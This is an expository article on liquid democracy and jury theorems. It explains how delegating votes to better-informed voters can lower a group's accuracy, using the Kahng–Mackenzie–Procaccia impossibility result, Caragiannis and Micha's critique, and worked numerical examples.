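# When delegated voting is less accurate than direct voting

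## Majority voting, delegation and the probability of a correct decision

In liquid democracy, each member of a group either votes personally or passes the vote to another member, who may pass it on again. It lies between direct voting, in which every voter casts one equally weighted vote and the majority decides, and representative democracy, in which voters choose delegates for a period of time. The German Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback, a software tool for liquid democracy, in 2010 (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*). More recently, liquid democracy has spread to DAOs, organisations whose members vote over a blockchain (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026, *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*).

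The argument for delegation is that most people have no time to study most questions. If they give their votes to someone who has studied the matter, the group should decide better, and often it does. But when nine people give their votes to a tenth, the group relies on one judgement instead of ten. Some of the mistakes made by ten separate voters would cancel out, whereas a mistake by the tenth person affects all ten votes. Whether delegation makes the group more accurate depends on whether the gain from better-informed voting is larger than the loss from having fewer separate judgements, and in a simple model one can calculate both.

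### Decisions with a correct answer

The calculation needs a standard of accuracy, so the model starts with a choice between two options, one of which is correct regardless of how the group discusses the matter or counts the votes. A criminal jury faces such a choice, since the defendant either committed the crime or did not. So does a panel of logicians voting on whether an argument is valid, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). *Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021) gives the political example of a country choosing between two economic policies. Once the country has settled on a measure of success, such as GDP in ten years, one policy will turn out better than the other, though nobody knows which on the day of the vote.

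A vote can be scored for accuracy only if it has a correct answer, and many votes do not clearly have one. If a club votes on the colour of its new curtains, neither the voters nor the majority can be mistaken. Whether moral questions have correct answers is disputed. Many political votes are ambiguous. In a presidential election, for example, voters may be judging which candidate would best promote the public good or which would best satisfy their own preferences. Until someone settles which question they are answering, there is no single standard for scoring the result.

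When people vote on their own interests, each voter has a personal correct answer, the option that really serves that voter. A separate family of jury theorems covers this case, in which the outcome can serve the common interest even though everyone votes selfishly. Delegation is harder to assess here because a good delegate would have to know what is good for the person delegating, and knowing more about one shared fact may not be enough.

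### Condorcet's jury theorem

A voter's competence is the probability that the voter picks the correct option when voting directly. A competence of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result about competence and majorities in 1785. He saw a collective decision more as a search for the best option than as a tally of wishes, and he wanted to know when to trust an assembly or tribunal to find it. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists the assumptions behind his answer. There are two options, one of them correct, and before the vote each is equally likely to be the correct one. A simple majority decides. All voters have the same competence p, and they vote independently, meaning that whether one voter was right gives no information about whether another was.

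Under these assumptions, if p is above 1/2, the probability of a correct majority rises with every pair of voters added to an odd-sized group, and it approaches 1 as the group grows without limit. For an odd number n of voters the probability is

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here h is the number of correct votes, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the n voters vote correctly. Each term is the probability of exactly h correct votes, and the sum includes every h that makes a majority.

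If three voters each have competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right with probability 0.648, which is higher than the 0.6 of any single voter. Five such voters reach 0.683, and 101 reach about 0.98. Accuracy rises much faster with group size when voters are more competent. At competence 0.8, thirteen voters are enough to pass 0.99, while at competence 0.52, 101 voters reach only about 0.66 and 1,000 reach about 0.90.

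The limit follows from the law of large numbers. If voters are independent and each is correct with probability p, the share of correct votes approaches p as the group grows. When p is above 1/2, that share is a majority. When p is below 1/2, it is a minority, and a larger group is more likely to be wrong. When p is exactly 1/2, group size makes no difference.

Independence is the most fragile of the assumptions. A secret ballot does not guarantee it, since voters who read the same misleading report will tend to err together, and a branch of the theory deals with such dependent voters. The assumption of equal competence is easier to drop. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) shows that, as the number of independent voters grows, the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 if their average competence stays at a fixed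 level above 1/2, and to 0 if it stays at a fixed level below 1/2, however competence is distributed among them. If the average is exactly 1/2, the limiting probability depends on that distribution and can lie anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.61.

Condorcet's version guarantees that a larger group is more accurate, but this one does not, because competences can differ. A small group can even be wrong more often than right when its average competence is above one half. Three voters with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28 have an average of 0.52, yet their majority is right only 48% of the time, because the infallible member needs at least one of the other two to agree. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, consider five people with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Their majority is right with probability 0.877, while either of the two best members alone would be right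 with probability 0.9. Giving everyone an equal vote can therefore waste expertise that delegation could put to use.

### Who may delegate to whom

The standard model of delegation comes from Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia. Voters form a network in which each voter knows some of the others, called neighbours. A voter approves a neighbour if the neighbour's competence exceeds the voter's own by at least a fixed margin, α. Voters may delegate only to neighbours they approve. In one of their examples, α is 0.15 and Alice, with competence 0.6, knows Bob (0.8), Carla (0.9), Dean (0.5) and Evelyn (0.7). Alice approves Bob and Carla but not Evelyn, whose competence is only 0.1 higher than hers.

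The model assumes that voters delegate only to people more competent than themselves. This favors delegation, since real voters sometimes choose less competent delegates. Kahng and colleagues made the assumption deliberately, so that any loss of accuracy could not be blamed on bad choices of delegate. The assumption also rules out cycles, because competence rises with each delegation and a vote can never return to someone who has already passed it on.

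For example, in a committee of seven with a margin α of 0.05, Ivo (competence 0.55) delegates to Jana (0.60), who delegates to Karim (0.70). Lena (0.60) also delegates to Karim, and Nils (0.60) delegates to Marta (0.65). Karim, Marta and Otto (0.60) vote directly, and no one delegates to Otto.

A final voter, called a "sink" in the technical papers, is someone who votes personally instead of delegating. A final voter's weight is the number of votes that person casts, including their own. Karim has weight 4, from Karim, Jana, Ivo and Lena. Marta has weight 2 and Otto has weight 1. The weights add up to 7 because delegation doesn't change the total number of votes. The option with the greater total weight wins, so Karim, with 4 of the 7 votes, decides the outcome however Marta and Otto vote. This is a small example of concentration, in which a few final voters hold many votes.

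Under a local delegation rule, each voter decides using only information about the people they know. "Delegate to a random approved neighbour, if you have one" is local. So is a more cautious rule under which a voter with approved neighbours delegates only if they have even more unapproved ones. In the strict version used by Kahng and colleagues, a voter can tell which neighbours are better by the margin α, but cannot rank those neighbours by competence. "Delegate to an approved neighbour who will not pass the vote on" is not local, because the voter would have to know what the neighbour is about to do. A local rule also cannot take account of how many votes a prospective delegate has already collected from people the voter does not know. In the committee, Ivo knows that Jana is better informed, but need not know that Karim exists.

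Halpern and colleagues instead drop the network and let any voter delegate to any other, with probabilities that depend on competence. Their model allows delegations to form cycles and counts every vote caught in one as wrong. Working systems have other features, such as delegation by topic and the right to withdraw a delegation, and Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos argue in *Modeling Liquid Democracy* that research which looks only at how votes are passed on misses part of liquid democracy. However, how votes are passed on is what matters most for accuracy on a single vote.

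### Gain, loss and two requirements

The gain from delegation is the probability that a group of voters decides correctly with delegation minus the probability that the same group decides correctly with direct voting, and a negative gain is called a loss.

Delegation makes the committee of seven less accurate. With delegation, Karim's vote decides the outcome, and he is right with probability 0.70. Under direct voting, the probability that at least four of the seven are right is about 0.74, so the gain from delegation is about −0.04. This happens even though everybody who delegated chose someone better informed, which raised the average competence behind the seven votes from 0.61 to 0.67.

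A four-point loss in a committee of seven might occur only because the committee is small. Kahng and colleagues therefore set two requirements that concern large electorates.

The first condition, do no harm, requires any loss to shrink to zero as the electorate grows, on every permitted instance. An instance is a network together with everyone's competence. For any tolerance, such as a tenth of a percentage point, there must be an electorate size beyond which no instance has a loss greater than that tolerance. This is demanding, because a rule that works well on almost every network still fails if, at ever larger sizes, there is one network on which it loses five percentage points. Losses in small groups do not count against a rule, so the loss in the committee of seven does not violate the condition.

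The second requirement, positive gain, is much less demanding. There must be some fixed amount, say one percentage point, such that at every sufficiently large size at least one instance has a gain of that amount or more. This requirement is mainly there to exclude the trivial rule "never delegate", which does no harm because it is direct voting.

Do no harm concerns the worst instance and positive gain the best, so a rule could satisfy both while making little difference to most groups. Whether a rule can satisfy both also depends on which instances are permitted. Kahng and colleagues permit every network and prove that no local delegation rule can then meet both requirements. Gilbert and colleagues state the requirements for a chosen class of instances, and the narrower the class, the easier it is to do no harm.

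### The mean and the spread of correct votes

The committee becomes less accurate even though its votes are more likely to be correct. Two quantities explain this: the average number of correct votes and how far the actual number tends to stray from that average.

Start with one voter of competence p, and score the vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The average score is p. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average of the squared score minus the square of the average score. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the squared score is the same as the score, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). For independent voters both averages and variances add up. Under direct voting, then, the number of correct votes has

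mean Σp and variance Σp(1 − p), summed over all voters.

With delegation, a final voter of weight w contributes either w correct votes or none. The average contribution is wp. Multiplying a random quantity by w multiplies its variance by w², so the number of correct votes has

mean Σwp and variance Σw²p(1 − p), summed over the final voters.

A voter's expected number of correct votes is proportional to the voter's weight, but the variance is proportional to the square of the weight. Almost all of the dispute over delegation follows from this difference. Ten independent voters of competence 0.6, with one vote each, supply six correct votes on average, with a variance of 10 × 0.24 = 2.4. One voter of competence 0.6 who casts ten votes also supplies six on average, but with a variance of 100 × 0.24 = 24, because the ten votes are either all correct or all wrong.

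The group decides correctly when more than half of the n votes are correct. What counts is therefore the margin by which the mean exceeds n/2, measured against the typical size of the fluctuations, which is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance):

(mean − n/2) ÷ standard deviation.

When many final voters take part and none carries too much weight, the number of correct votes closely follows a normal distribution. The probability of a correct decision then depends only on the expected number of correct votes minus half the total, divided by the standard deviation. When this ratio is 0, the probability is 50%; at 1 it is about 84%, and at 2 about 98%. Kahng and colleagues proved that the approximation becomes exact as the number of voters n goes to infinity, provided that every voter's weight grows more slowly than the square root of n and all competences stay at least a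 fixed distance from 0 and 1.

Delegation to better-informed voters raises the expected number of correct votes, which makes a correct decision more likely. Concentrating votes among fewer voters raises the standard deviation, which makes a correct decision less likely only if the expected number is above n/2. If it is below n/2, a larger standard deviation helps. For example, a thousand independent voters who are each correct with probability 0.45 will reach a correct majority less than once in a thousand votes, but if they all delegate to one of their number, the decision will be correct 45% of the time.

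### A worked example with 1,000 voters

Consider an electorate of 1,000 in which 900 people have competence 0.52 and 100 have competence 0.6. A coin toss settles any tie.

Under direct voting, the expected number of correct votes is 900 × 0.52 + 100 × 0.6 = 528. The variance is 900 × 0.52 × 0.48 + 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 248.64, so the standard deviation is 15.8. The expected number is 28 votes above 500, or 1.78 standard deviations, so the majority is right about 96% of the time.

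If the 900 delegate their votes evenly to the 100, each better-informed voter casts ten votes. The mean rises to 100 × 10 × 0.6 = 600, so the margin more than triples, from 28 to 100. The variance rises even faster, to 100 × 10² × 0.24 = 2,400, which gives a standard deviation of 49. The ratio of margin to standard deviation is 100 ÷ 49 = 2.04, which corresponds to about a 98% probability of a correct decision. Delegation helps here, though perhaps less than one would expect from the rise in the mean.

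If all the votes instead end up with only ten of the 100, at 100 votes each, the mean is still 10 × 100 × 0.6 = 600. But the variance is now 10 × 100² × 0.24 = 24,000 and the standard deviation is 155, so the ratio falls to 0.65. The bell curve is only a rough guide with so few final voters, so it is better to calculate the probability directly. At least six of the ten are right with probability 0.633, and they split five to five with probability 0.201. The coin toss decides half of those ties correctly, so the probability of a correct decision is 0.633 + 0.100 = 0.733, or about 73%.

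This last arrangement departs slightly from the model, because ninety of the better-informed voters delegate to equals, whom they would not approve as delegates. If those ninety cast their own votes and only the 900 delegate, the ten have 91 votes each and the decision is right about 83% of the time. The improvement comes almost entirely from the five-to-five splits, which the ninety single votes now decide correctly about 97% of the time.

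| Arrangement | Final voters | Mean correct votes | Standard deviation | Margin ÷ standard deviation | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | 1,000 | 528 | 15.8 | 1.78 | 96% |
| The 900 delegate evenly to all 100 | 100 | 600 | 49.0 | 2.04 | 98% |
| The 900 delegate to ten, the other ninety vote | 100 | 600 | 141.1 | 0.71 | 83% |
| All votes end up with ten | 10 | 600 | 154.9 | 0.65 | 73% |

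The second and third rows differ by fifteen points, even though they have the same number of final voters and the same mean. The number of final voters is therefore a poor measure of concentration. The sum of the squared weights is a much better one, at 10,000 in the second row and 82,900 in the third.

If k of the better-informed voters share all 1,000 votes equally, the ratio is about 0.204 × √k, which matches the 1.78 of direct voting when k is about 76. With fewer delegates than that, direct voting is more accurate. In every case, each of the 900 voters who delegate replaces a 0.52 chance of being correct with a 0.60 chance. The difference between a 98% and a 73% chance of a correct decision comes from how many other people chose the same delegate, which a voter following a local rule cannot see.

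## The view that no local delegation rule is safe on every network

The committee of seven lost four percentage points by delegating, and in 2018 Kahng and colleagues proved that such a loss can persist however large the group. They showed that no local delegation rule can both do no harm and have positive gain when every network is permitted.

### The star

The example behind the theorem is a star-shaped network. The voter at the centre has competence 4/5. The other voters, the leaves, each have competence 2/3 and know only the centre. The margin α is 1/10, so every leaf approves the centre.

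If voters delegate whenever they have an approved neighbour, every leaf delegates and the centre casts all n votes. The group is then right exactly when the centre is right, so its probability of being right is 4/5 for every n. The voters' average competence is a little above 2/3, so under direct voting the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 as n grows. The gain from delegation therefore tends to 4/5 − 1 = −1/5.

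With two leaves, the group is right 80% of the time under either method. Delegation stays at 80% as leaves are added, while direct voting rises to 83% with four leaves, 90% with ten, and more than 99.9% with a hundred.

Delegation raises the expected number of correct votes from about 0.67n to 0.8n, but it also raises the standard deviation from about 0.47√n to 0.4n. With delegation, the expected number of correct votes is therefore 0.75 standard deviations above half, whatever the size of the group. Under direct voting it is about 0.35√n standard deviations above half, a margin that grows without limit as the group grows.

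### Why a more careful rule has the same problem

A local rule cannot let leaves delegate to the centre only in stars where this helps, because a leaf does not have the information to tell those stars from the ones where it does harm. In a 2021 lecture, Procaccia compared two stars, each with a centre of competence 0.8. If the leaves have competence 0.4, delegation raises a large group's accuracy from nearly 0 under direct voting to 0.8. If they have competence 0.6, direct voting is almost always right, and delegation lowers accuracy from nearly 1 to 0.8.

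A leaf in either star knows only one person and, if α is below 0.2, approves that person. A local rule must therefore treat the leaves of both stars alike. If they delegate, the second group loses 20 percentage points of accuracy, and if they don't, the first group misses out on a gain of 80 points.

Having each leaf delegate only some of the time protects some stars but not others. Suppose each leaf delegates with probability 1/10. In the second star, when the centre is wrong, the nine leaves in ten who still vote for themselves supply correct votes equal to 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the total, which is a majority. In a star whose leaves have competence 0.55, they supply only 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5%, so the group is wrong when the centre is wrong. Direct voting is still almost certain to be right in a large group of such leaves, so the loss is again 20 points. If the probability of delegation is lowered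 further, the same failure occurs in stars whose leaves have competence closer to one half.

Other refinements fail in similar ways, though on different networks. If voters delegate only when they have at least two approved neighbours, the rule fails on a star with two centres. If they delegate only when most of their neighbours are unapproved, it fails on a star with added links between the leaves, who don't approve one another because they are equally competent. Kahng and colleagues generalised this into a method that works against any local rule.

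### From one delegation to many

If a local rule has positive gain, it does better than direct voting on some network, so some voter on that network must delegate with a positive probability ρ. Suppose this voter has m neighbours and approves k of them. Because the rule is local, any voter on any network who approves k of m neighbours also delegates with probability ρ.

The lemma uses positive gain only to establish that at least one voter sometimes delegates on some network. The theorem therefore means that direct voting is the only local rule that does no harm on every network.

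Kahng and colleagues then build a network in which a great many voters are in that same position. It has k centres and a large number of leaves, and each leaf is linked to all k centres and to m − k other leaves. The leaves are equally competent, and the centres' competence exceeds theirs by more than α. Each leaf therefore has m neighbours and approves only the k centres, so it delegates to one of them with probability ρ. The centres approve nobody and vote directly.

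This may not be enough to do harm. If ρ is small, most leaves keep their votes, and the few delegated votes may not matter. So the last ingredient is a large number of voters who have no neighbours at all. They can't delegate under any rule, and their competence is a dial that the builder of the network can turn. The builder sets it so that two things hold:

- under direct voting, the expected number of correct votes is slightly more than half of the total;
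- with delegation, the correct votes cast by people other than the centres are expected to fall slightly short of half.

If all k centres then vote wrongly, the group decides wrongly, even though it would almost certainly have decided correctly without delegation.

For example, suppose that under some rule a voter who approves three of ten neighbours delegates with probability 1/4, and that a network has three centres of competence 0.8, 20,000 leaves of competence 0.4 and 20,000 unconnected voters of competence 0.65. About 5,000 of the leaves will delegate. A majority of the 40,003 votes is 20,002.

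| Expected correct votes | Direct voting | Delegation, on average | Delegation, when all three centres are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast by the centres | 2 | 4,002 | 0 |
| Cast by the leaves | 8,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Cast by unconnected voters | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Total | 21,002 | 23,002 | 19,000 |

Delegation adds 2,000 correct votes on average. But if all three centres are wrong, which happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, the group falls a thousand votes short of a majority. Otherwise, at least one centre is right and casts about a third of the delegated votes, which is enough for a majority. The group is therefore right 99.2% of the time with delegation and practically always under direct voting.

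### Why chance does not upset the construction

The figures in the table are expectations, and actual counts will differ from them. The proof must show that the differences are too small to matter. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its expected value. If X is the sum of n independent quantities that each equal 0 or 1, then

Pr(X differs from its mean by at least ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²/n).

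Choosing ε = √(n ln(2/δ)/2) keeps this probability at or below δ. With 40,003 voters and δ = 0.001, ε is about 390 votes. The example leaves a thousand votes to spare on each side, so the probability is far below 0.001.

Kahng and colleagues apply the inequality three times, and each result holds with probability at least 1 − δ. First, direct voting produces a correct majority. Second, the number of leaves who delegate is close to its expected value. Third, when that number is close to its expected value, the correct votes cast by people other than the centres fall short of half.

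Write p for the centres' competence. All k centres err with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so with delegation the group errs with probability at least (1 − p)ᵏ(1 − δ)². Direct voting is right with probability at least 1 − δ. Subtracting one from the other gives

loss ≥ (1 − p)ᵏ(1 − δ)² − δ.

The proof works only if δ can be made as small as desired, which requires a wide enough margin on both sides of the halfway mark. The margin comes from the correct votes that the leaves would have cast themselves but delegated instead. The average number of these votes is ρ times the number of leaves times the leaves' competence. It grows in proportion to the number of leaves, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of voters, so a large enough star provides the margin however small ρ is. As δ goes to zero, the guaranteed loss tends to (1 − p)ᵏ. This limit depends on the rule and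 the centres but does not shrink as the electorate grows, so the rule violates the do-no-harm condition.

The same comparison shows how few people have to delegate for delegation to be less accurate than direct voting. In their proof, Kahng and colleagues add as many unconnected voters as the argument allows, which makes the number of leaves roughly proportional to √n for a given δ. In an electorate of a million, suppose that 7,500 leaves of competence 0.4 all delegate to one centre of competence 0.8, and that the other 992,499 voters are unconnected and have competence 0.5023. Fewer than 1% of voters delegate, but the contest is so close that their votes decide it. Direct voting is right about 99.9% of the time, and delegation about 80%.

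*When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) proves that a rule does no harm if fewer than n^(1/2−ε) of the n voters delegate, for some fixed ε above zero, and all competences stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. The chance variation in the total number of correct votes is then so much larger than the number of delegated votes that delegation hardly ever changes the result.

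### How large the loss is

The guaranteed loss falls quickly as k rises. With centres of competence 0.8, it is 0.2 when voters require only one approved neighbour before delegating, 0.04 when they require two and 0.008 when they require three. This suggests that a group could respond to the theorem by asking members to delegate only if they approve several people, and to choose among them at random. The group would then have to accept the small loss that remains.

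The proof guarantees a loss of at least (1 − p)ᵏ for every ρ, but it counts only the cases in which all the centres are wrong. On some networks the group errs more often than that. For example, the plain star, with leaves of competence 2/3, could have several centres of competence 4/5, with every leaf delegating to one of them at random. In a large group each centre would then have a nearly equal share of the votes, so the group would err whenever most of the centres did.

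| Number of centres, k | Loss guaranteed by the proof | Loss on the plain star when all leaves delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 3.3% |

Requiring three approved neighbours instead of one reduces the loss on this star by only half. Requiring more reduces it further, but much more slowly than the formula suggests.

The loss also depends on the centres' competence, which need not be high, because a centre only has to be better than the leaves by the required margin. If the centres have competence 0.3 and the leaves 0.1, three centres are all wrong with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and the builder can still choose unconnected voters who make direct voting almost certain to succeed. The published proof also uses leaves with competence below one half. It sets the centres' competence as far above one half as the leaves' is below it,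 so the difference between them can exceed any margin α less than 1.

Delegation can still do harm if we exclude voters this bad, who may be unusual. If everybody has a competence above one half, the guaranteed loss is less than (1/2)ᵏ, so it is below a tenth of a percentage point when k = 10. But in both the original star and the star with leaves of competence 0.55, every voter is better than a coin toss, and delegation still lowers accuracy by 20 points.

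### Why well-chosen delegates make the result stronger

Kahng and colleagues prove that delegation can make a group less accurate even when votes move only to more competent people. This assumption favors delegation, so a critic could use it to dismiss a proof that delegation works, but it strengthens a proof that delegation can fail. The group in their network becomes less accurate even though nobody misjudges an expert, follows a celebrity or gives a vote to a friend.

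Kahng and colleagues accept that the assumption is restrictive, but defend it because it isolates the effect of having many votes depend on one person's judgement. It does exclude a few helpful delegations, since a group that would probably get the wrong answer by voting directly can gain from concentrating its votes, even in the hands of somebody slightly less competent. But few people would defend liquid democracy for that reason.

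Voters in the model cannot rank their approved neighbours, but the theorem does not depend on this restriction. In the 2021 journal version, Kahng and colleagues point out that a ranking would change nothing, because all the centres in their network are equally competent. Even if a ranking led every leaf to delegate to the same centre, it would concentrate the votes further. On a star with three centres of competence 0.8, the loss is 10.4% when leaves choose at random and 20% when they all choose the same centre.

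Even if voters knew each other's competences exactly, no local delegation rule would be safe on every network, provided that nobody is infallible and nobody is certain to be wrong. Suppose that voters with competence 0.55 delegate only when they know somebody with competence of at least 0.95. In a star network where the leaves have competence 0.55 and the centre has 0.95, every leaf delegates to the centre, who is wrong 5% of the time. The loss falls to 5%, but it remains at every large size. Delegating only to infallible people would be safe, since their votes are always correct, but this rule would be useless to most groups.

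### Which parts of "local" the proof uses

The result also applies to ordinary proxy voting, where a delegate may not delegate further, because in the proof the leaves delegate directly to the centres and the centres vote. The proof does not depend on every restriction that "local" implies. Telling voters whether a prospective delegate intends to vote or delegate would not make the rule safe, because on these networks every approved neighbour votes personally.

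The proof requires voters in the same position to behave in the same way. Without this assumption, the fact that one voter delegates would not imply that thousands do. In the 2021 version, a voter may put approved neighbours in an arbitrary order, for example to choose the first on a list, but may not treat a neighbour differently because of that person's identity within the whole electorate. The definition also excludes rules such as "delegate only if you have an even membership number". This is reasonable because such a rule would in effect be a central plan for deciding who delegates, even though each voter could follow it alone.

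In practice, it matters more that a leaf with one approved neighbour can't tell whether it is that person's only follower or one of a million. Kahng and colleagues show that a cap on weights avoids the problem under mild assumptions about competence, but to enforce it, somebody has to see the whole group's delegations.

The proof also assumes that voters do not use the size of the electorate when deciding whether to delegate. The values of k, m and ρ come from one network and stay fixed as the star grows. If voters in an electorate of n people delegated only when they approved at least √n of their neighbours, k would have to grow with n, and (1 − p)ᵏ would tend to zero for any fixed p. The construction would then no longer give a lasting loss, so the proof does not cover such a rule, although the rule could still be unsafe for other reasons.

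In some networks a voter can work out the size of the electorate. If everybody knows everybody, it is the voter's number of neighbours plus one. Without assuming that voters know the size of the electorate, Chatterjee and colleagues found local rules that do no harm on networks of this kind and on some others where no voter is much better connected than the rest.

### What a worst case can establish

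For every local rule that ever leads to delegation, there is a network on which the rule does lasting harm. The network is chosen after the rule, by finding a situation in which voters delegate under that rule and designing a network around it. The theorem does not imply that all such rules do harm on the same network. For example, a rule that tells voters never to delegate when they have a single neighbour is safe on the original star, because nobody there would delegate, but it does harm on a different network.

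An organisation choosing a rule for its own members needs the rule to work only on its own network, or on a few networks that change slowly. The theorem gives it no reason to think that its network resembles the one designed to defeat its rule. In a network like that, many members would have the same few people as their approved neighbours, and they would delegate enough votes to change the result when those people were wrong. Finding out whether this is true of the organisation requires information about its members, which mathematics about all possible networks cannot provide.

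On the other hand, some harmful networks resemble familiar groups. A star with one centre is an extreme case of a group with one well-known expert. On this network, direct voting is more accurate than "delegate to a random approved neighbour, if you have one", which is about the simplest rule anybody would suggest. This is true of the original star even though the correct option wins the direct vote there by about two to one on average. The full construction, with its thousands of unconnected voters and finely adjusted competences, is needed only for rules under which people hardly ever delegate.

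The theorem also doesn't imply that the loss is large. A rule violates do no harm if there are ever larger networks on which it loses at least some fixed amount of accuracy, even a thousandth of a percentage point. A group might accept a rule whose worst loss was that small if the rule often gained ten points. The theorem doesn't distinguish that rule from one that loses 20 points, because both fail the requirement. Weighing a rule's possible gains against its possible losses requires knowing how large they are.

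Later summaries tend to shorten the result. Gilbert and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe it as showing that no local rule can match direct voting in every case and beat it in some. This is true, but it makes the requirement sound stricter than it was. Under the "do no harm" requirement, a rule may be less accurate than direct voting as long as the loss does not persist as the electorate grows. Kahng and colleagues proved that local rules that ever lead to delegation fail even this more forgiving test.

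Halpern and colleagues, including Procaccia, who co-wrote the original theorem, raise a different objection. They do not dispute the proof, but they write that the negative conclusion "relies heavily on modeling assumptions". In particular, they question whether voters delegate only to people they know personally, since voters may have heard of experts they have never met. They also draw competences at random from a distribution, partly to avoid edge cases. Someone constructing a counterexample can then no longer set each voter's competence to create the finely balanced electorate that the general proof depends on.

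In the 2021 version of the original paper, Kahng and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether a given rule would be expected to do better than direct voting on a random network with random competences. A rule could fail their worst-case test and still do better by this measure if the networks where it causes harm are rare enough. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every group, but it leaves open what will happen in most groups until someone establishes which networks are likely.

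## The view that better-informed delegates can still make the group worse

Kahng and colleagues assumed that a vote should go to somebody better informed. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, Caragiannis and Micha (2019) started from the same model and questioned that assumption. They showed that any local rule can be almost 50 percentage points less accurate than the better of two very simple alternatives, and that a group sometimes does best when a voter delegates to somebody less competent. They also showed that finding the most accurate delegations is computationally hard.

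### Two electorates that look the same to a voter

Their first network is a star together with many unconnected voters, called partisans. Some partisans always vote correctly and the rest always vote wrongly. Each leaf has competence 1/2, and the centre's competence is higher by slightly more than the margin α. Each leaf knows only the centre, so under a local rule all the leaves delegate with the same probability, regardless of the partisans.

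For example, an electorate of 10,001 voters might have one centre with competence 0.6, 1,000 leaves and 9,000 partisans. A majority is 5,001 votes. Each leaf tosses a coin to decide whether to delegate.

In the first electorate, 4,551 partisans vote correctly, so the group needs 450 more correct votes. Under direct voting, the leaves cast about 500 correct votes, with a standard deviation of 16, which is nearly always enough. If half the leaves delegate to the centre, the other half cast only about 250 correct votes, so the group is right only if the centre votes correctly.

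In the second electorate, 4,000 partisans vote correctly, so the group needs all 1,001 remaining votes to be correct too. That practically never happens under direct voting, or under the coin-toss rule, where about 500 leaves still vote personally and would all have to be right. If every leaf delegates, however, the centre alone decides the outcome.

| Partisans who vote correctly | Direct voting | Half the leaves delegate | All the leaves delegate |
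|---|---|---|---|
| 4,551 of 9,000 | 99.9% | 60% | 60% |
| 4,000 of 9,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 60% |

In both electorates the coin-toss rule does as badly as the worse of the two extremes. Caragiannis and Micha prove that every local rule has an electorate of this kind on which its accuracy is at least 1/2 − α − δ below that of the better extreme, where δ can be arbitrarily small. If leaves delegate at least half the time, this happens in the first kind of electorate, where the accuracy of direct voting approaches 1 and the rule's is only about 1/2 + α. If they delegate less than half the time, it happens in the second kind, where full delegation is right with probability of about 1/2 + α and the rule's accuracy approaches 0.

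This differs from a loss compared with direct voting, because direct voting also fails in the second electorate. "Never delegate" is therefore among the rules that do badly under the theorem. As with Procaccia's two stars, the leaves can't tell which electorate they are in. In the first electorate, delegation is less accurate than direct voting, and the loss is larger than the original star's 20 points because the centre can be barely better than a coin toss.

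Caragiannis and Micha also doubt that poorly informed voters would choose well-informed delegates. A voter with competence 0.1 is usually confident of the wrong answer, so somebody with competence 0.7 looks misinformed to that voter. Caragiannis and Micha therefore assume that voters with competence below 1/2 delegate to people who are even less competent. The theorem doesn't depend on this assumption, since the leaves in both electorates above have competence of exactly 1/2 and delegate to somebody more competent.

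### When a less informed delegate helps

Caragiannis and Micha illustrate the second result with a group of five. The members are here called Ada, who is always right, Ben (competence 0.5), Cleo (0.7), Dov (0.6) and Eva (0.5). Dov can delegate to Ben or Cleo, Eva can delegate only to Cleo, and the other three must vote, so there are six possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Mean correct votes | Standard deviation | Correct decision |
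|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | 3.3 | 0.97 | 79.5% |
| Dov delegates to Ben | 3.2 | 1.21 | 67.5% |
| Dov delegates to Cleo | 3.4 | 1.16 | 77.5% |
| Eva delegates to Cleo | 3.5 | 1.15 | 79.0% |
| Dov and Eva both delegate to Cleo | 3.6 | 1.46 | 70.0% |
| Dov delegates to Ben, Eva to Cleo | 3.4 | 1.36 | 85.0% |

If Dov and Eva both choose Cleo, the best-informed person they can reach, the mean rises from 3.3 to 3.6. But the standard deviation rises by half, and accuracy drops by nearly ten points. This is the same loss as in the committee of seven.

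In the best arrangement, Dov delegates to Ben, who is less competent than he is. The group needs three correct votes and always has Ada's. Eva has delegated to Cleo, so Cleo casts two votes, and whenever she is right the group is right, whatever Ben and Dov do. When she is wrong, the group needs both of the remaining votes to be correct. Ben and Dov are both right 30% of the time if they vote separately, but if Ben casts both votes, both are correct 50% of the time. Delegation helps in this case because it increases the spread in the number of correct votes, which benefits a group whose expected number is below half. Here the expected number is 2.1 out of five when Ben and Dov vote separately. The overall mean and standard deviation don't explain why this arrangement is best, because the normal approximation is poor with so few voters.

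The improvement comes from pooling the two votes, and Ben's lower competence makes it smaller. If Ben could delegate to Dov instead, the group would be right 88% of the time, but Ben doesn't have that option.

Caragiannis and Micha give a second example in which the effect grows with the size of the group. Slightly fewer than half of the voters are unconnected and always wrong. The others form a star in which each leaf has competence 1 − ε and the centre has 1 − 2ε, where ε is small. With 201 voters, 100 of them unconnected, the majority is right only if all 101 voters in the star are right. If ε = 0.01, this happens under direct voting with probability 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36%, and the probability tends to zero as the group grows. If the leaves all delegate to the centre, the group is right 98% of the time at any size.

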